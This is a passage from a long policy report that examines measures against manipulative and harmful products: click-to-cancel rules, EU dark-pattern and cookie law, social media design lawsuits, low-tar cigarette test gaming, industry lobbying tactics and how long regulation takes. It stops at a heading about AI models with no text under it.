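A lawsuit fixes only one company's interface, and does so years late. In October 2024 the FTC tried to cover every seller with a rule requiring a way to cancel that was "at least as easy to use" as the way to sign up (quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC's Click-to-Cancel Rule*). Industry groups sued, and a federal appeals court struck the rule down on 8 July 2025, six days before it was due to take effect.

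The Eighth Circuit vacated the FTC's click-to-cancel rule on procedural grounds. If a rule will cost the economy more than $100 million a year, the FTC must publish a preliminary analysis of its costs and alternatives so that businesses can respond. The agency first estimated a smaller cost and never published the analysis. Mondaq's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC's Click-to-Cancel Rule Days Before Enforcement* notes that the judges said they were not endorsing deceptive subscriptions. Party politics doesn't explain the outcome, since the FTC defended the rule in court under Republican leadership even though both Republican commissioners had voted against it (Covington, *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC Negative Option Rule*, 2025).

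The FTC has since invited comments on whether to write a new rule. ROSCA still applies, and states and cities have added their own requirements. California's stricter renewal law took effect on 1 July 2025 (Newby, Melcher and colleagues, 2025, *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC’s Click-To-Cancel Rule*). New York City has required cancelling to be as easy as signing up since 1 October 2026 (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*). A company that sells nationwide may find it cheaper to build one simple cancellation process than to keep a harder one for customers outside California and New York City.

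### The European approach

European law has gone further towards banning manipulative design in general. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The article doesn't apply to practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers, so most subscription traps and cookie banners fall outside it. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly because its blue tick misled users about whether the company had verified an account.

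Other parts of the Act require large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, and the Commission has used these against addictive design. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened a case. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and by August had made a binding promise not to bring them back in the EU. This is one of the fastest successes of any countermeasure, though TikTok gave up only a new feature. In February 2026 the Commission made a preliminary finding against TikTok's core features, including infinite scroll, autoplay and personalized recommendations.

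The Digital Fairness Act, which would also restrict loot boxes, would reach far more companies. It would turn the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty specific obligations, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that the act would ban dark patterns such as false claims that a product has almost sold out, and that fines for cross-border abuses could reach 6 per cent of global turnover.

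In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the proposal's ideas but question its scope and coherence. They also discuss its use of delegated acts, which let the Commission fill in details without a new law. This could matter a great deal because a company can redesign a screen in an afternoon.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that the proposal includes an off switch for addictive features. The digital rights campaigner Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. Few people used screen-time limits before researchers offered them, which supports this objection. Switching addictive features off by default would probably do much more.

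### Cookie banners

Europe's cookie rules show the risk of relying on users' choices. Since 2009, EU law has required websites to get consent before storing non-essential cookies, including those that track people for advertising. In 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) set a stricter standard for consent, and consent banners spread across the web.

The rule left websites to design the request, and many designed it to steer users towards accepting. Typically, according to Jotwell, an eye-catching "accept" button blocks the page and refusing takes several confusing screens. In 2020 Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 British sites that used the most popular banner software and found that only 11.8 per cent met basic legal requirements. In their experiment, removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

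Each legal decision on cookie consent ruled out one design. The EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent. In January 2022 the French regulator fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them. Google began adding a "reject all" button that spring. Some publishers then gave readers a choice between accepting tracking and paying for a subscription.

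Users also tired of the consent banners and stopped reading them, as they do with other frequent warnings. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that sites accept a refusal in one click, wait six months before asking again, and eventually obey a preference set once in the browser. The browser setting is the most promising of these because companies that profit from consent would no longer control how users are asked for it.

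### Feeds as defective products

American law largely protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Lawyers for young people have therefore argued that the platforms' design is at fault, particularly endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. They argue that a social media company owes its users the same care in design that a carmaker owes its customers.

The first of these cases to reach a verdict, in Los Angeles in March 2026, concerned a young woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. The jury found Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, negligent and awarded her $6 million, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark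 jury verdict* (2026), and YouTube appealed within days. In a separate case in March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms.

The verdict is consistent with the trials in which leaving Instagram barely improved adults' average well-being, because a jury decides whether a product harmed one person, not the average user. But causation is harder to prove for one person, since a troubled teenager usually has other problems that could explain the harm, and the companies made that argument.

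The $6 million award equals what Meta takes in roughly every 15 minutes. The case matters because thousands of similar claims are pending, and lawyers on both sides use early verdicts to estimate what those claims are worth. Two thousand awards of the same size would total $12 billion. Most of these claims could fail if the appeal courts decide that a feed's design is inseparable from the posts it displays.

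### Where persuasion ends

Lying about a price is plainly illegal, but many dark patterns contain no false statement. For example, a button labeled "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping" accurately described what shoppers gave up by clicking it. Every interface also influences its users, because one button has to come first.

*What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) reviewed 20 papers and found that researchers disagreed about what defines a dark pattern. It suggested judging designs by their effects on individual welfare, society and people's autonomy, and by whether they defeat the purpose of a law. *Regulating Dark Patterns* (Brenncke, 2023) argues that autonomy is the standard behind the EU's rules, which protect consumers with ordinary biases as well as perfectly rational ones. An autonomy standard fits the psychology better than a test based on lies, but judges still have to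 decide how much pressure a design can apply before a choice is no longer free.

Luguri and Strahilevitz's results suggest a way to estimate the share of acceptances that a manipulative design causes. With the mild design, 25.8 per cent of people accepted, but 11.3 per cent would have done so anyway. The design therefore accounts for (25.8 − 11.3) ÷ 25.8, or 56 per cent, of the acceptances. The share for the aggressive design is 73 per cent. With either design, a person who accepted probably did so because of the design. Companies that run A/B tests already have such figures, and courts can demand them.

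This test can also flag good designs, because explaining a useful product clearly can double sales too. It needs a second question, such as how many customers later regret the purchase. A rule that cancelling must be as easy as joining avoids this problem because an inspector can count the clicks, but it works only for choices with an obvious opposite.

### Whether interfaces improved

In July 2022, after complaints from European consumer groups and at regulators' insistence, Amazon agreed to let customers in the EU cancel Prime in two clicks. It evidently knew how to build a simpler process, but it kept the old one, Iliad, in the US until about April 2023, seven years after launch, and changed it then under pressure from the FTC. Even after the change, cancelling took five clicks on a computer and six on a phone, according to the FTC's complaint as reported in MediaPost's *Amazon Used Dark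 Patterns to Dupe Prime Subscribers*.

Legal threats have also improved some cookie banners. In 2021 the Austrian privacy group noyb sent draft complaints to more than 500 companies and gave them a month to comply. The companies fixed 42 per cent of the violations without being fined, though 82 per cent of the companies still broke the rules in some way.

Dark patterns remain common in subscriptions. In early 2024, consumer protection authorities from 26 countries checked 642 websites and apps selling subscriptions and found at least one possible dark pattern on 76 per cent of them. The inspectors chose the sites themselves and had no earlier count for comparison, so the figure doesn't show whether the problem was getting better or worse.

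## How industries weaken countermeasures

When a warning or rule threatens sales, a company can make its product safer, or it can adjust the product to pass the official test, dispute the evidence or try to stop the rule. Cigarette makers used all three evasions for decades, and lawsuits later forced them to release millions of internal papers. Their low-tar cigarettes are the best-documented case of a product that passed a test but remained harmful.

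### How a machine measured tar

After smokers learned that tar causes cancer, many wanted to know which brands had the least. In 1967 the FTC began testing brands with a smoking machine, which draws fixed puffs from a cigarette and traps the tar on a pad. *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco* (Winnall, Haynes and colleagues, 2024) describes the very similar ISO test, an international standard that the industry favours. The machine takes a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute. The results compare brands fairly only if people smoke them all the same way.

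Cigarette manufacturers put tiny holes in the paper around the filter. Each puff pulls in fresh air as well as smoke, so the machine that tests cigarettes collects less tar. But smokers want a certain amount of nicotine, and they can get it by drawing harder, smoking more cigarettes, or covering the holes with their lips or fingers. Researchers call this compensation, and it increases smokers' intake of tar as well as nicotine.

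Suppose that each millilitre of undiluted smoke carries 0.04 mg of tar and a cigarette lasts ten puffs:

| | Puff | Share of air from holes | Undiluted smoke per puff | Tar per cigarette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No holes, machine | 35 ml | 0% | 35 ml | 14 mg |
| Holes, machine | 35 ml | 50% | 17.5 ml | 7 mg |
| Holes, smoker draws harder | 55 ml | 50% | 27.5 ml | 11 mg |
| Holes, smoker also covers some of them | 55 ml | 25% | 41.3 ml | 16.5 mg |

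The official figure would be 7 mg for both smokers of the ventilated cigarette. The third row slightly understates the smoker's intake because, according to *Approaches for the design of reduced toxicant emission cigarettes*, the holes usually let in a smaller share of air when someone draws harder.

Winnall and colleagues tested 24 popular Australian cigarettes with the ISO method and with a Canadian one, which takes 55-millilitre puffs every 30 seconds and blocks all the ventilation holes. The Canadian method gave tar readings 268 per cent higher on average. Cigarettes with more ventilation produced less tar in the ISO test, but not when the holes were blocked. Few smokers block every hole, so the Canadian test doesn't exactly match real smoking either.

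### What the companies knew

In 1961 Philip Morris's director of research observed that people who switched to high-filtration cigarettes often smoked more of them (Cummings, Roberson and colleagues, *Illusion of filtration*, 2023). Public Citizen (2007), a consumer group that supported the government in court, quoted later company papers. One from 1966 described the "illusion of filtration" as no less important than the fact of filtration. Another, from 1974, stated that "people do not smoke like the machine" and recommended testing cigarettes by machine because "it gives low numbers". By 2000, low-tar brands made up 87 per cent of American cigarette sales.

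The US government sued the main cigarette companies in 1999 under a racketeering law written for organized crime. In August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* that they had deceived the public for more than 50 years about the dangers of smoking, the addictiveness of nicotine and their control of nicotine levels. She found that they had sold light cigarettes to keep worried smokers from quitting, though they had known for decades that these cigarettes did not meaningfully reduce risk.

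Philip Morris said the law and the evidence did not support the fraud ruling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. But the companies' lawyer told the appeal judges that the companies had not challenged any finding of fact, as the US Department of Justice pointed out in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*. The appeals court upheld the fraud findings in 2009.

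Kessler banned words such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrections. She could not make them give up past profits, because an appeals court had ruled in 2005 that the racketeering law didn't allow it. According to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, the corrections appeared in newspapers and on television only in 2017 and 2018, after years of appeals. By then, someone who had switched to Marlboro Lights in the early 1970s could have been smoking them for about 45 years.

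### Whether low-tar cigarettes were any safer

The best evidence on harm comes from following smokers over time. In 2004 Jeffrey Harris and colleagues reported on an American study of more than 900,000 adults. Smokers of very low-tar, low-tar and medium-tar filter cigarettes died of lung cancer at similar rates. Only smokers of high-tar cigarettes without filters died of it at a higher rate.

The filter itself has a somewhat better record. *Systematic review with meta-analysis of the epidemiological evidence in the 1900s* found that people who smoked only filter cigarettes had about 31 per cent less risk of lung cancer than people who smoked only plain ones. Peter Lee, who co-wrote it, has long advised tobacco companies, but Harris's results point the same way. Cummings and colleagues offer another explanation for the lower risk, that filter cigarettes contained less tobacco. The comparison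 doesn't support the claim for light cigarettes, since regular brands had filters too.

Ventilation holes in cigarette filters may even have done harm. The US Surgeon General concluded in 2014 that changes in cigarette design had increased adenocarcinoma, a type of lung cancer, according to CancerNetwork's *Review Suggests FDA Should Tighten Regulations on Filtered Cigarettes*. The evidence that the holes were responsible is suggestive but not conclusive.

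### The test survives

Bans on the word "light" did not remove the ventilation holes in cigarette filters. After Australia ended the word's use in 2006, companies switched to names such as "smooth" and kept the pack colours that smokers associated with each strength. When plain packaging removed the colours in 2012, companies put the colour names in product names instead. Winnall's group found that "gold" cigarettes still had more ventilation than "red" ones. A newer Australian law also bans colour names.

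The European Union limits tar to 10 mg a cigarette but measures it with the ISO test. In 2018 the Dutch public health institute tested 100 brands by the Canadian method and found up to 26 times the stated tar and nicotine, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tar, nicotine in cigarettes far exceed official test results* (2018). A ratio that high comes from a very heavily ventilated cigarette. *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?*, on the Dutch campaign site TabakNee, gives an average of two to three times the stated amounts.

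A Dutch youth foundation asked the authorities to enforce the limit based on what smokers actually inhale. In 2022 a Rotterdam court gave the country's product safety agency six weeks to start doing so (DutchNews.nl, *Cigarette testing method may downplay tar, nicotine content, court rules*, 2022). But in April 2026 the EU's highest court ruled that the foundation could not demand a different test. The European Commission could still change the method, but so far independent testing has exposed the problem without changing the cigarettes.

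### Similar strategies in other industries

Researchers study this behaviour as part of the "commercial determinants of health", the ways businesses affect people's health for better or worse. The field began with tobacco, alcohol and food, and *A Call for Broadening the Analysis of Corporate Political Activities* (2025) argues for including social media. The field has documented what companies do better than it has measured the results. *Reviewing ecosystems of evidence* (2026) acknowledges that researchers have identified many mechanisms but not yet fully evaluated them.

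Tobacco companies began spreading doubt about the science in January 1954, when they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in newspapers across the United States. The statement denied that anyone had proved a link with cancer, although the companies had already documented many carcinogens in smoke. A Brown & Williamson paper from the late 1960s summed up the strategy as "Doubt is our product". Doubt could keep people smoking even if the companies did not win the argument, because a smoker with present bias only needs a reason not to quit today.

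Industries can also weaken countermeasures less visibly, by paying for favourable research. Cristin Kearns and colleagues found in 2016 that the American sugar industry had paid Harvard scientists for a 1967 review that played down sugar's role in heart disease and blamed fat. The review did not mention the payment.

A company can also abandon research when it dislikes the results. Court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025 allege that Meta dropped a study after people who left Facebook for a week felt less depressed and lonely. Meta replied that the study's method was flawed. The company has not hidden all its unwelcome results, since it also helped run the much larger election experiment, which was published and found a small benefit from leaving.

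Gambling companies have stressed personal responsibility. British bookmakers adopted the slogan "When the fun stops, stop" and for years printed "fun" in the largest letters. Philip Newall and colleagues tested the slogan in randomized online experiments and found no sign that it reduced betting. The slogan also implies that gamblers who can't stop have only themselves to blame, which draws attention away from the speed of gambling machines.

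Self-regulation can delay a law. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) describes a 1989 planning paper written for a large tobacco company in Britain. The planning paper shows that companies knew voluntary agreements were ineffective and promoted them partly to prevent binding rules. One early agreement included "health hints" for smokers, such as "leave a long stub". British game companies later offered voluntary principles on loot boxes and often broke them.

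Gilmore and colleagues conclude that voluntary schemes do not work where profits conflict with health, but Britain's salt programme suggests that supervision can matter more than whether a scheme is voluntary. From 2003 the government's food agency pressed manufacturers to use less salt, set targets and checked progress. People ate less salt even though no law required manufacturers to do so. In 2011 ministers moved the work into a looser partnership with industry. Anthony Laverty and colleagues estimated that men's daily salt intake in England fell by 0.20 grams a year before the move and by 0.11 grams a year afterwards.

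An industry can benefit from a lawsuit even if it loses, because the case can delay a countermeasure for years. Scotland passed a minimum price for alcohol in 2012, but a legal challenge by the Scotch Whisky Association delayed it until 2018. Grant Wyper and colleagues later estimated that the policy prevented about 156 deaths a year. If it would have worked equally well from 2013, the five-year delay led to roughly 780 deaths.

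Companies can also persuade a higher level of government to overrule a lower one. In 2018, soft drink companies backed a ballot measure that would have made it harder for California cities to raise any tax. They withdrew it when the state banned new local taxes on soft drinks until 2031.

Sellers can look for products or countries that a rule doesn't cover. American law once let the Food and Drug Administration regulate nicotine only if it came from tobacco, so the vape brand Puff Bar switched to synthetic nicotine in 2021. Congress closed the gap the next year. Two weeks after Kessler's ruling, tobacco companies asked her to let them keep using the terms "light" and "low tar" outside the United States, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Racketeering Verdict*. She refused, but the appeals court later narrowed her power over foreign sales.

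Poorer countries often struggle to enforce the rules they have. *Tobacco industry interference* documents how cigarette companies resisted a Bangladeshi requirement to print picture warnings on the upper half of packs. More than seven years later, the warnings were still on the lower half, where they are easier to miss.

### What has limited these strategies

Forced disclosure has probably done the most to counter these tactics. Researchers began publishing studies of leaked tobacco company documents in 1995, and lawsuits forced the companies to release far more. Gilmore and colleagues credit these revelations with helping to start negotiations for the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which took effect in 2005. The documents also supplied much of the evidence for the 2006 ruling. Voluntary disclosure is weaker, because some scientists don't declare who paid them even though many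 journals ask, and companies can route money through other organizations.

Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's interests. Its guidelines advise officials to meet companies only when necessary, to do so openly, and to reject partnerships and voluntary agreements. A review of the treaty's first decade ranked the article among the least implemented provisions. By 2025, 102 countries had reported at least one measure to implement it, according to *Implementing the World Health Organization*, a 2026 study of Indian states.

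*Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 countries on a 100-point index of industry interference. Each additional ten points was associated with weaker tobacco policies and a daily smoking rate among adults that was 1.7 percentage points higher. In an analysis of 72 countries, the link with policy remained, but the link with smoking could have been due to chance.

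Causation could also run the other way, since an industry with more customers has more political influence. The United States never ratified the treaty, yet only 9 per cent of its adults still smoke. Article 5.3 is therefore not essential to reducing smoking, though it may help governments less able to resist industry pressure.

### When the industry is right

Some industry objections are correct. Courts struck down the American "click to cancel" rule because the FTC had skipped a required analysis. FindLaw's *A Judge Accepts a Claim Paralleling the Mafia and the Tobacco Industry* questioned whether an American judge could control the wording on French cigarette packs, and the appeal court partly shared that concern.

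Companies have also been right about side effects. They warned that high tobacco taxes would feed a black market, and Australia now has a large one. The district court in The Hague rejected British American Tobacco's suit against the Dutch state over its ban on flavoured vapes (Rechtbank Den Haag, 2024), but a lawful ban can still push some people back to smoking. Abigail Friedman and colleagues found that cigarette sales rose under American restrictions on vape flavours.

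The industry's claim that its newer products are safer than cigarettes is the hardest case, because the industry said the same of light cigarettes. For vapes, though, independent evidence supports the claim. *Biomarkers of potential harm in people switching from smoking tobacco* drew on trials in which researchers gave vapes to smokers. Compared with people who kept smoking, those who switched completely had lower levels of 12 out of 13 substances and other signs linked to disease. Smokers chose whether to switch, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But these measurements are much harder to manipulate than a machine's reading, because they come from people's bodies.

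Gilmore and colleagues want to keep companies out of writing health policy but let governments consult them about how to carry it out. These roles are hard to separate. Drinks makers know better than officials how much sugar they can take out of a recipe, but they also have a reason to understate it. Ministers who dropped a higher levy on the sweetest drinks after talking to "stakeholders" may have heard good arguments or just felt pressure, and the public can't tell which without seeing what was said.

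Dismissing an argument as a tactic leaves open whether it is true. A warning about lost jobs serves a company's interests whether or not the jobs are at risk. Kessler identified fraud by comparing what executives told the public with what their own scientists had told them, rather than inferring it from the profit motive. Regulators who can see a company's research could make the same comparison in any industry, and it would sometimes show that the company had been telling the truth.

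## How long societies take to respond, and what the stronger countermeasures share

Countermeasures arrive late partly because industry resists them, but also because harm can appear late and take years to prove. The table gives four dates for each of five products. An empty cell means there is no convincing evidence yet.

| Product | Mass adoption | First strong evidence of harm | First major binding rule | First measured fall |
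|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes (US) | 1920s | 1950 | 1966, warnings on packs | 1964, use; after 1990, lung cancer deaths in men |
| Betting terminals (Britain) | Early 2000s | | 2019, £2 stake limit | 2019, takings |
| Loot boxes (worldwide) | Early 2010s | | 2017, disclosure of odds in China | |
| Sugary drinks (Britain) | Mid-20th century | 2012, weight gain in children | 2018, tiered levy | 2016 to 2018, sugar content |
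| Social media (worldwide) | About 2010 | 2020, small effect in adults | 2023, EU Digital Services Act | 2026, Australian children's accounts |

Betting terminals and loot boxes have no date for strong evidence because most studies of their users' gambling problems can't separate cause from effect. The 2019 fall for betting terminals is a fall in revenue. William Hill reported much lower machine revenue within months of the stake limit, but that doesn't show that fewer people had gambling problems.

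### How the choice of dates changes the answer

Rimányi, Quick and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of combatting market-driven epidemics*, measured the time from the first credible suspicion of harm to the peak in American consumption. For cigarettes they count 51 years, from 1912, when the physician Isaac Adler published a book linking smoking to cancer, to 1963. Starting instead in 1954, when Doll and Hill published the first results of their study of doctors, gives nine years. Measuring from 1950 until men's lung cancer deaths fell gives about 40.

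For sugar, the same researchers date the first suspicion to 1957, the peak in consumption to 1999 and the compelling evidence to 2006. By these dates, Americans began to cut down seven years before the evidence was compelling. The 2006 date is also doubtful, because it refers to a trial of 48,835 women that tested a low-fat diet. That trial did more to weaken the case against fat than to prove the case against sugar.

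How long Britain took to regulate betting terminals depends on which rule is counted. It took about five years to bring in a law, effective in 2007, that limited them to four per shop and £100 a stake. It took more than 15 years to make a rule that changed how people gambled.

The end date matters most when use falls but harm doesn't. American doctors wrote 62 per cent fewer opioid prescriptions in 2022 than in 2011, according to Rimányi's group, but deaths from opioids did not fall. Many people who were already addicted apparently switched to heroin and later to fentanyl.

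The date of a "first measured fall" also depends on when researchers checked. *Post-policy evaluation lags of tobacco and nicotine product policies* (Aziz, Hayes and colleagues, 2026) found 21 suitable studies, 12 of which measured results one to two years after a rule took effect. In Saskatchewan, Canada, a smoke-free law seemed to reduce exposure to smoke in cars within a year but showed no effect the following year. Cancer takes far longer to respond. *Can public health policies on alcohol and tobacco reduce a cancer epidemic?* linked Australian policies from the 1960s and 1980s to changes in cancer deaths over the following 20 years.

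### Why successful cases mislead

Rimányi and colleagues studied only products whose use had already fallen substantially, so their sample makes the usual wait look shorter than it is. Suppose governments regulated three products after 10, 20 and 30 years, and two others remain unregulated after 40. The average wait for the regulated products is 20 years, but the average for all five is at least 28 and will rise as long as the last two stay unregulated.

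Looking only at successes also makes it hard to tell what caused them. Rimányi's group argues that an authoritative warning helped reverse the growth in each product's sales, but warnings may be just as common among products whose sales kept growing. For example, governments agreed on an international code against marketing baby formula in 1981, yet more children now drink formula than ever. A list of harmful products leaves out false alarms, where waiting was the right decision.

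### What predicts that a country will tax sugary drinks

Moreno Loaeza, Lara-Castor and colleagues, in *Understanding sugar-sweetened beverage tax implementation globally* (2026), avoided this problem by keeping countries without a tax in their data. They followed 183 countries from 1990 to 2024, and 64 of them introduced a sugary drinks tax for health reasons. For each country characteristic, they estimated a hazard ratio. Among countries that don't yet have a tax, this ratio compares how likely those that differ in the characteristic are to adopt one at any given time. A ratio above 1 means that adoption is more likely.

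| Characteristic | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes prevalence | 1.22 | 1.05 to 1.43 |
| Obesity prevalence | 1.14 | 1.00 to 1.29 |
| GDP per person, for each extra $10,000 | 1.19 | 1.06 to 1.34 |
| Sociodemographic index | 0.70 | 0.57 to 0.86 |
| Sugary drink intake | 0.77 | 0.42 to 1.39 |

An extra $10,000 per person goes with a 19 per cent higher rate of adoption, and an extra $20,000 with a rate about 42 per cent higher (1.19 × 1.19). Among equally rich countries, those that score higher on the sociodemographic index, which combines income, education and fertility, are less likely to act. In Tufts University's *South and Southeast Asia Lead the World on Taxing Sugary Drinks* (2026), Moreno Loaeza suggests that this is because such countries have stronger health systems and less diet-related disease. The lower level of disease can't explain much, because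 the model already adjusts for diabetes and obesity.

How much people drink did not predict a tax, though the confidence interval is too wide to rule out a real effect. If governments respond to disease rather than consumption, they will act late, because diabetes takes years to develop.

Taxes on sugary drinks have still spread quickly. *Global patterns in price elasticities of sugar-sweetened beverage intake* lists Norway (1981) and Samoa (1984) among the first countries to adopt them. By March 2026 there were 83 national taxes and 17 local ones, according to the Global Food Research Program's *Fiscal policies* (2026). WHO's *Cheaper drinks will see a rise in noncommunicable diseases and injuries* (2026) reports taxes in at least 116 countries. That total is higher than 64 partly because it includes taxes without a health purpose.

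Most of these taxes are too small to do much. The WHO puts the median at about 2 per cent of the price of a common soft drink. Studies of such taxes have found a price elasticity of −1.59, so a 2 per cent price rise would cut sales by about 3 per cent. Health Policy Watch reports that global consumption of sugary drinks has risen by 14 per cent since 2013. Only 5 per cent of the taxes in Moreno Loaeza's study depend purely on sugar content, the feature that led British manufacturers to change their recipes.

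### Why the response is slow

Societies respond more slowly when a product's harm takes years to appear. Nobody could have measured the full effect of smoking on lung cancer in 1925, because most smokers hadn't smoked for long enough. Harm from social media might appear sooner, but it is hard to prove. In 2025, a report by 14 academics for the UK government found no experiments testing whether healthy adolescents feel better if they spend less time on social media. Only one of the seven evidence reviews they assessed was of high quality.

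Governments can also delay their response by asking for more proof. Hocherman, Trop and Ghermandi (2025), in *Time lags in environmental governance*, describe a 27-year gap between the discovery of acid rain in North America and the American law that dealt with it. A large federal research programme took up the last decade of that gap. They also cite the argument that a manufacturer has little reason to investigate its own product if regulators act only on evidence of harm. European chemicals law reverses this incentive by requiring companies to provide safety information before they sell.

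Another cause is that the profits go to a few companies while the losses are spread across many people. Suppose a product costs each of 50 million people £10 a year and earns its maker £400 million. The public loses £100 million more than the company gains, but few people would spend a week lobbying to save £10, while the company can afford a department of lobbyists. Timing makes this worse because, as the European Environment Agency explained in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the costs of prevention are usually tangible and immediate, while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer and come later.

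In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described several of these problems as a single dilemma. A technology is easiest to change when it is new, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then, people have built businesses and habits around the technology.

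TikTok's experience in Europe fits this well. The company quickly gave up its new scheme for rewarding viewers, whereas regulators didn't challenge infinite scroll until the whole industry depended on it. Removing infinite scroll would be technically simple, since it is software, but companies would lose the revenue that depends on it.

The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that new technologies are fairly easy to control when they cause harm in familiar ways, such as by emitting a known pollutant. Control is harder when the harm depends on how people behave, as it does with smartphones and social media. But responding to even an unfamiliar danger need not take decades. Hocherman and colleagues cite a gap of 13 years between the first scientific paper on damage to the ozone layer and a global agreement, compared with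 55 to 58 years for mercury, DDT and the industrial chemicals known as PCBs.

Collingridge advised keeping options open and preferring decisions that are easy to correct. For example, a regulator could approve a new kind of gambling machine for three years in a few places, before thousands of shops depend on it.

### Comparing the cases

| Countermeasure | Did exposure fall? | Did harm fall? | How did sellers respond? | When did results appear? |
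|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco control, US | Yes, from 42% of adults to 9% | Yes | Light cigarettes, disputed science, lawsuits | Use from 1964, deaths decades later |
| Slot machine removal, Norway | Yes, from 18.7% of people to 1.5% | Probably, for some years | Lawsuit | Within a year |
| Online slot limits, Britain | No, total play rose | Not shown | Kept the games within the limits | None clear |
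| Loot box ban, Belgium | Unclear, 82 of 100 top games still had them | Not shown | A few withdrew, many ignored it | None clear |
| Sugar levy, Britain | Yes, 46% less sugar per litre | Some signs | New recipes | Before anyone paid |
| Gambling self-exclusion | Yes, for many who join | Weak evidence | Unlicensed sites target members | Immediately |
| Minimum age, Australia | Accounts yes, use barely | Not after three months | Weak age checks | Within three months |
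| GLP-1 drugs | Yes, 24% less food in one trial | Yes | Foods designed for users | Within months |

These cases broadly suggest that rules on the product work better than appeals to the user. Britons got less sugar without having to decide anything, while the bookmakers' slogan "When the fun stops, stop" had no visible effect on betting. Information about smoking is an important exception, since American consumption began to fall before any law restricted cigarettes. Some rules on products also fail because they control the wrong thing. Low-tar cigarettes, for example, passed the official test but were no safer. GLP-1 drugs fit neither category, because they change the user's appetite directly.

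Norway's results suggest that removing a product works better than limiting it, but no study has compared the two for the same product in the same country. Norway did both, first removing its gambling machines and later bringing back fewer of them with a cap on losses. Removal can be dangerous when people depend on the product and the alternatives are worse, as happened with opioids in the United States. It is safer when the substitute is fairly harmless, as when sweetener replaces sugar.

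Belgium and Australia both show that a strict law can achieve little if companies don't comply. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that only about two thirds of the 408 adolescents in the Australian study had faced any kind of age check. The checks most often relied on a photo or on users stating their own age. Between 15 and 19 per cent had used a fake account. The text of a law matters at least as much as its enforcement, because the text determines how much enforcement the law needs. Tax officials can collect a drinks levy from a limited number of manufacturers and importers, but a ban on loot boxes requires someone to inspect tens of thousands of games.

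Smoking is the best evidence that norms and laws strengthen each other, though their effects are hard to separate. The sugar levy worked without a supporting change in norms. A change in doctors' professional norms may have done more to curb opioid prescribing than a legal penalty did. US authorities punished Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, in 2007 for misleading people about the risk of addiction, but prescriptions kept rising until the CDC declared an epidemic of overprescribing in 2011. Rimányi and colleagues conclude that a warning has to reach the people who decide how much is consumed, in this case doctors. The timing supports their conclusion but doesn't prove it.

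The stronger measures also tended to reach people who had not asked for help. It also mattered whether sellers could comply and still make a profit. A drinks company could replace sugar with sweetener and keep its customers. Cigarette makers had no comparably harmless product to offer until vapes arrived, so they had more reason to fight. A social media company is closer to the cigarette makers' position, because it loses advertising revenue if it makes its feed less compelling.

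### Whether the delay is getting shorter

In the table of dates, the time from mass adoption to the first major rule falls from about 40 years for cigarettes to about 13 for social media and roughly five for loot boxes. Part of this improvement is only apparent, because a digital product that will take 40 years to regulate can't be in the table yet. Early rules are also often weak, like China's requirement to publish loot box odds. The time until use or harm falls is more important, but there is no such date for loot boxes and only a modest result for social media.

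Meanwhile, products change much faster. A cigarette in 1960 was similar enough to one in 1950 for Doll and Hill's findings to remain relevant. But if a company updates its app every week, the app will have changed about 104 times by the time researchers evaluate a rule after two years. By the time a regulator proves one feature harmful, the company may have replaced it.

Some researchers therefore want to change how much evidence governments require and who has to produce it. The psychologist Amy Orben and the computer scientist Nathan Matias propose a standard of "minimum viable evidence". According to the University of Cambridge, regulators could start testing interventions based on weaker evidence if a company obstructed independent research and hid its own safety tests. The report for the UK government suggests exploring ways to make companies measure outcomes such as mood during the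 experiments they already run, and share the results. An A/B test can involve millions of people and finish in weeks, so this could greatly shorten the wait for evidence. Acting on weaker evidence would produce more false alarms, but these would do less damage if the rules were easy to reverse.

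## Whether trained AI models can adapt to being exploited

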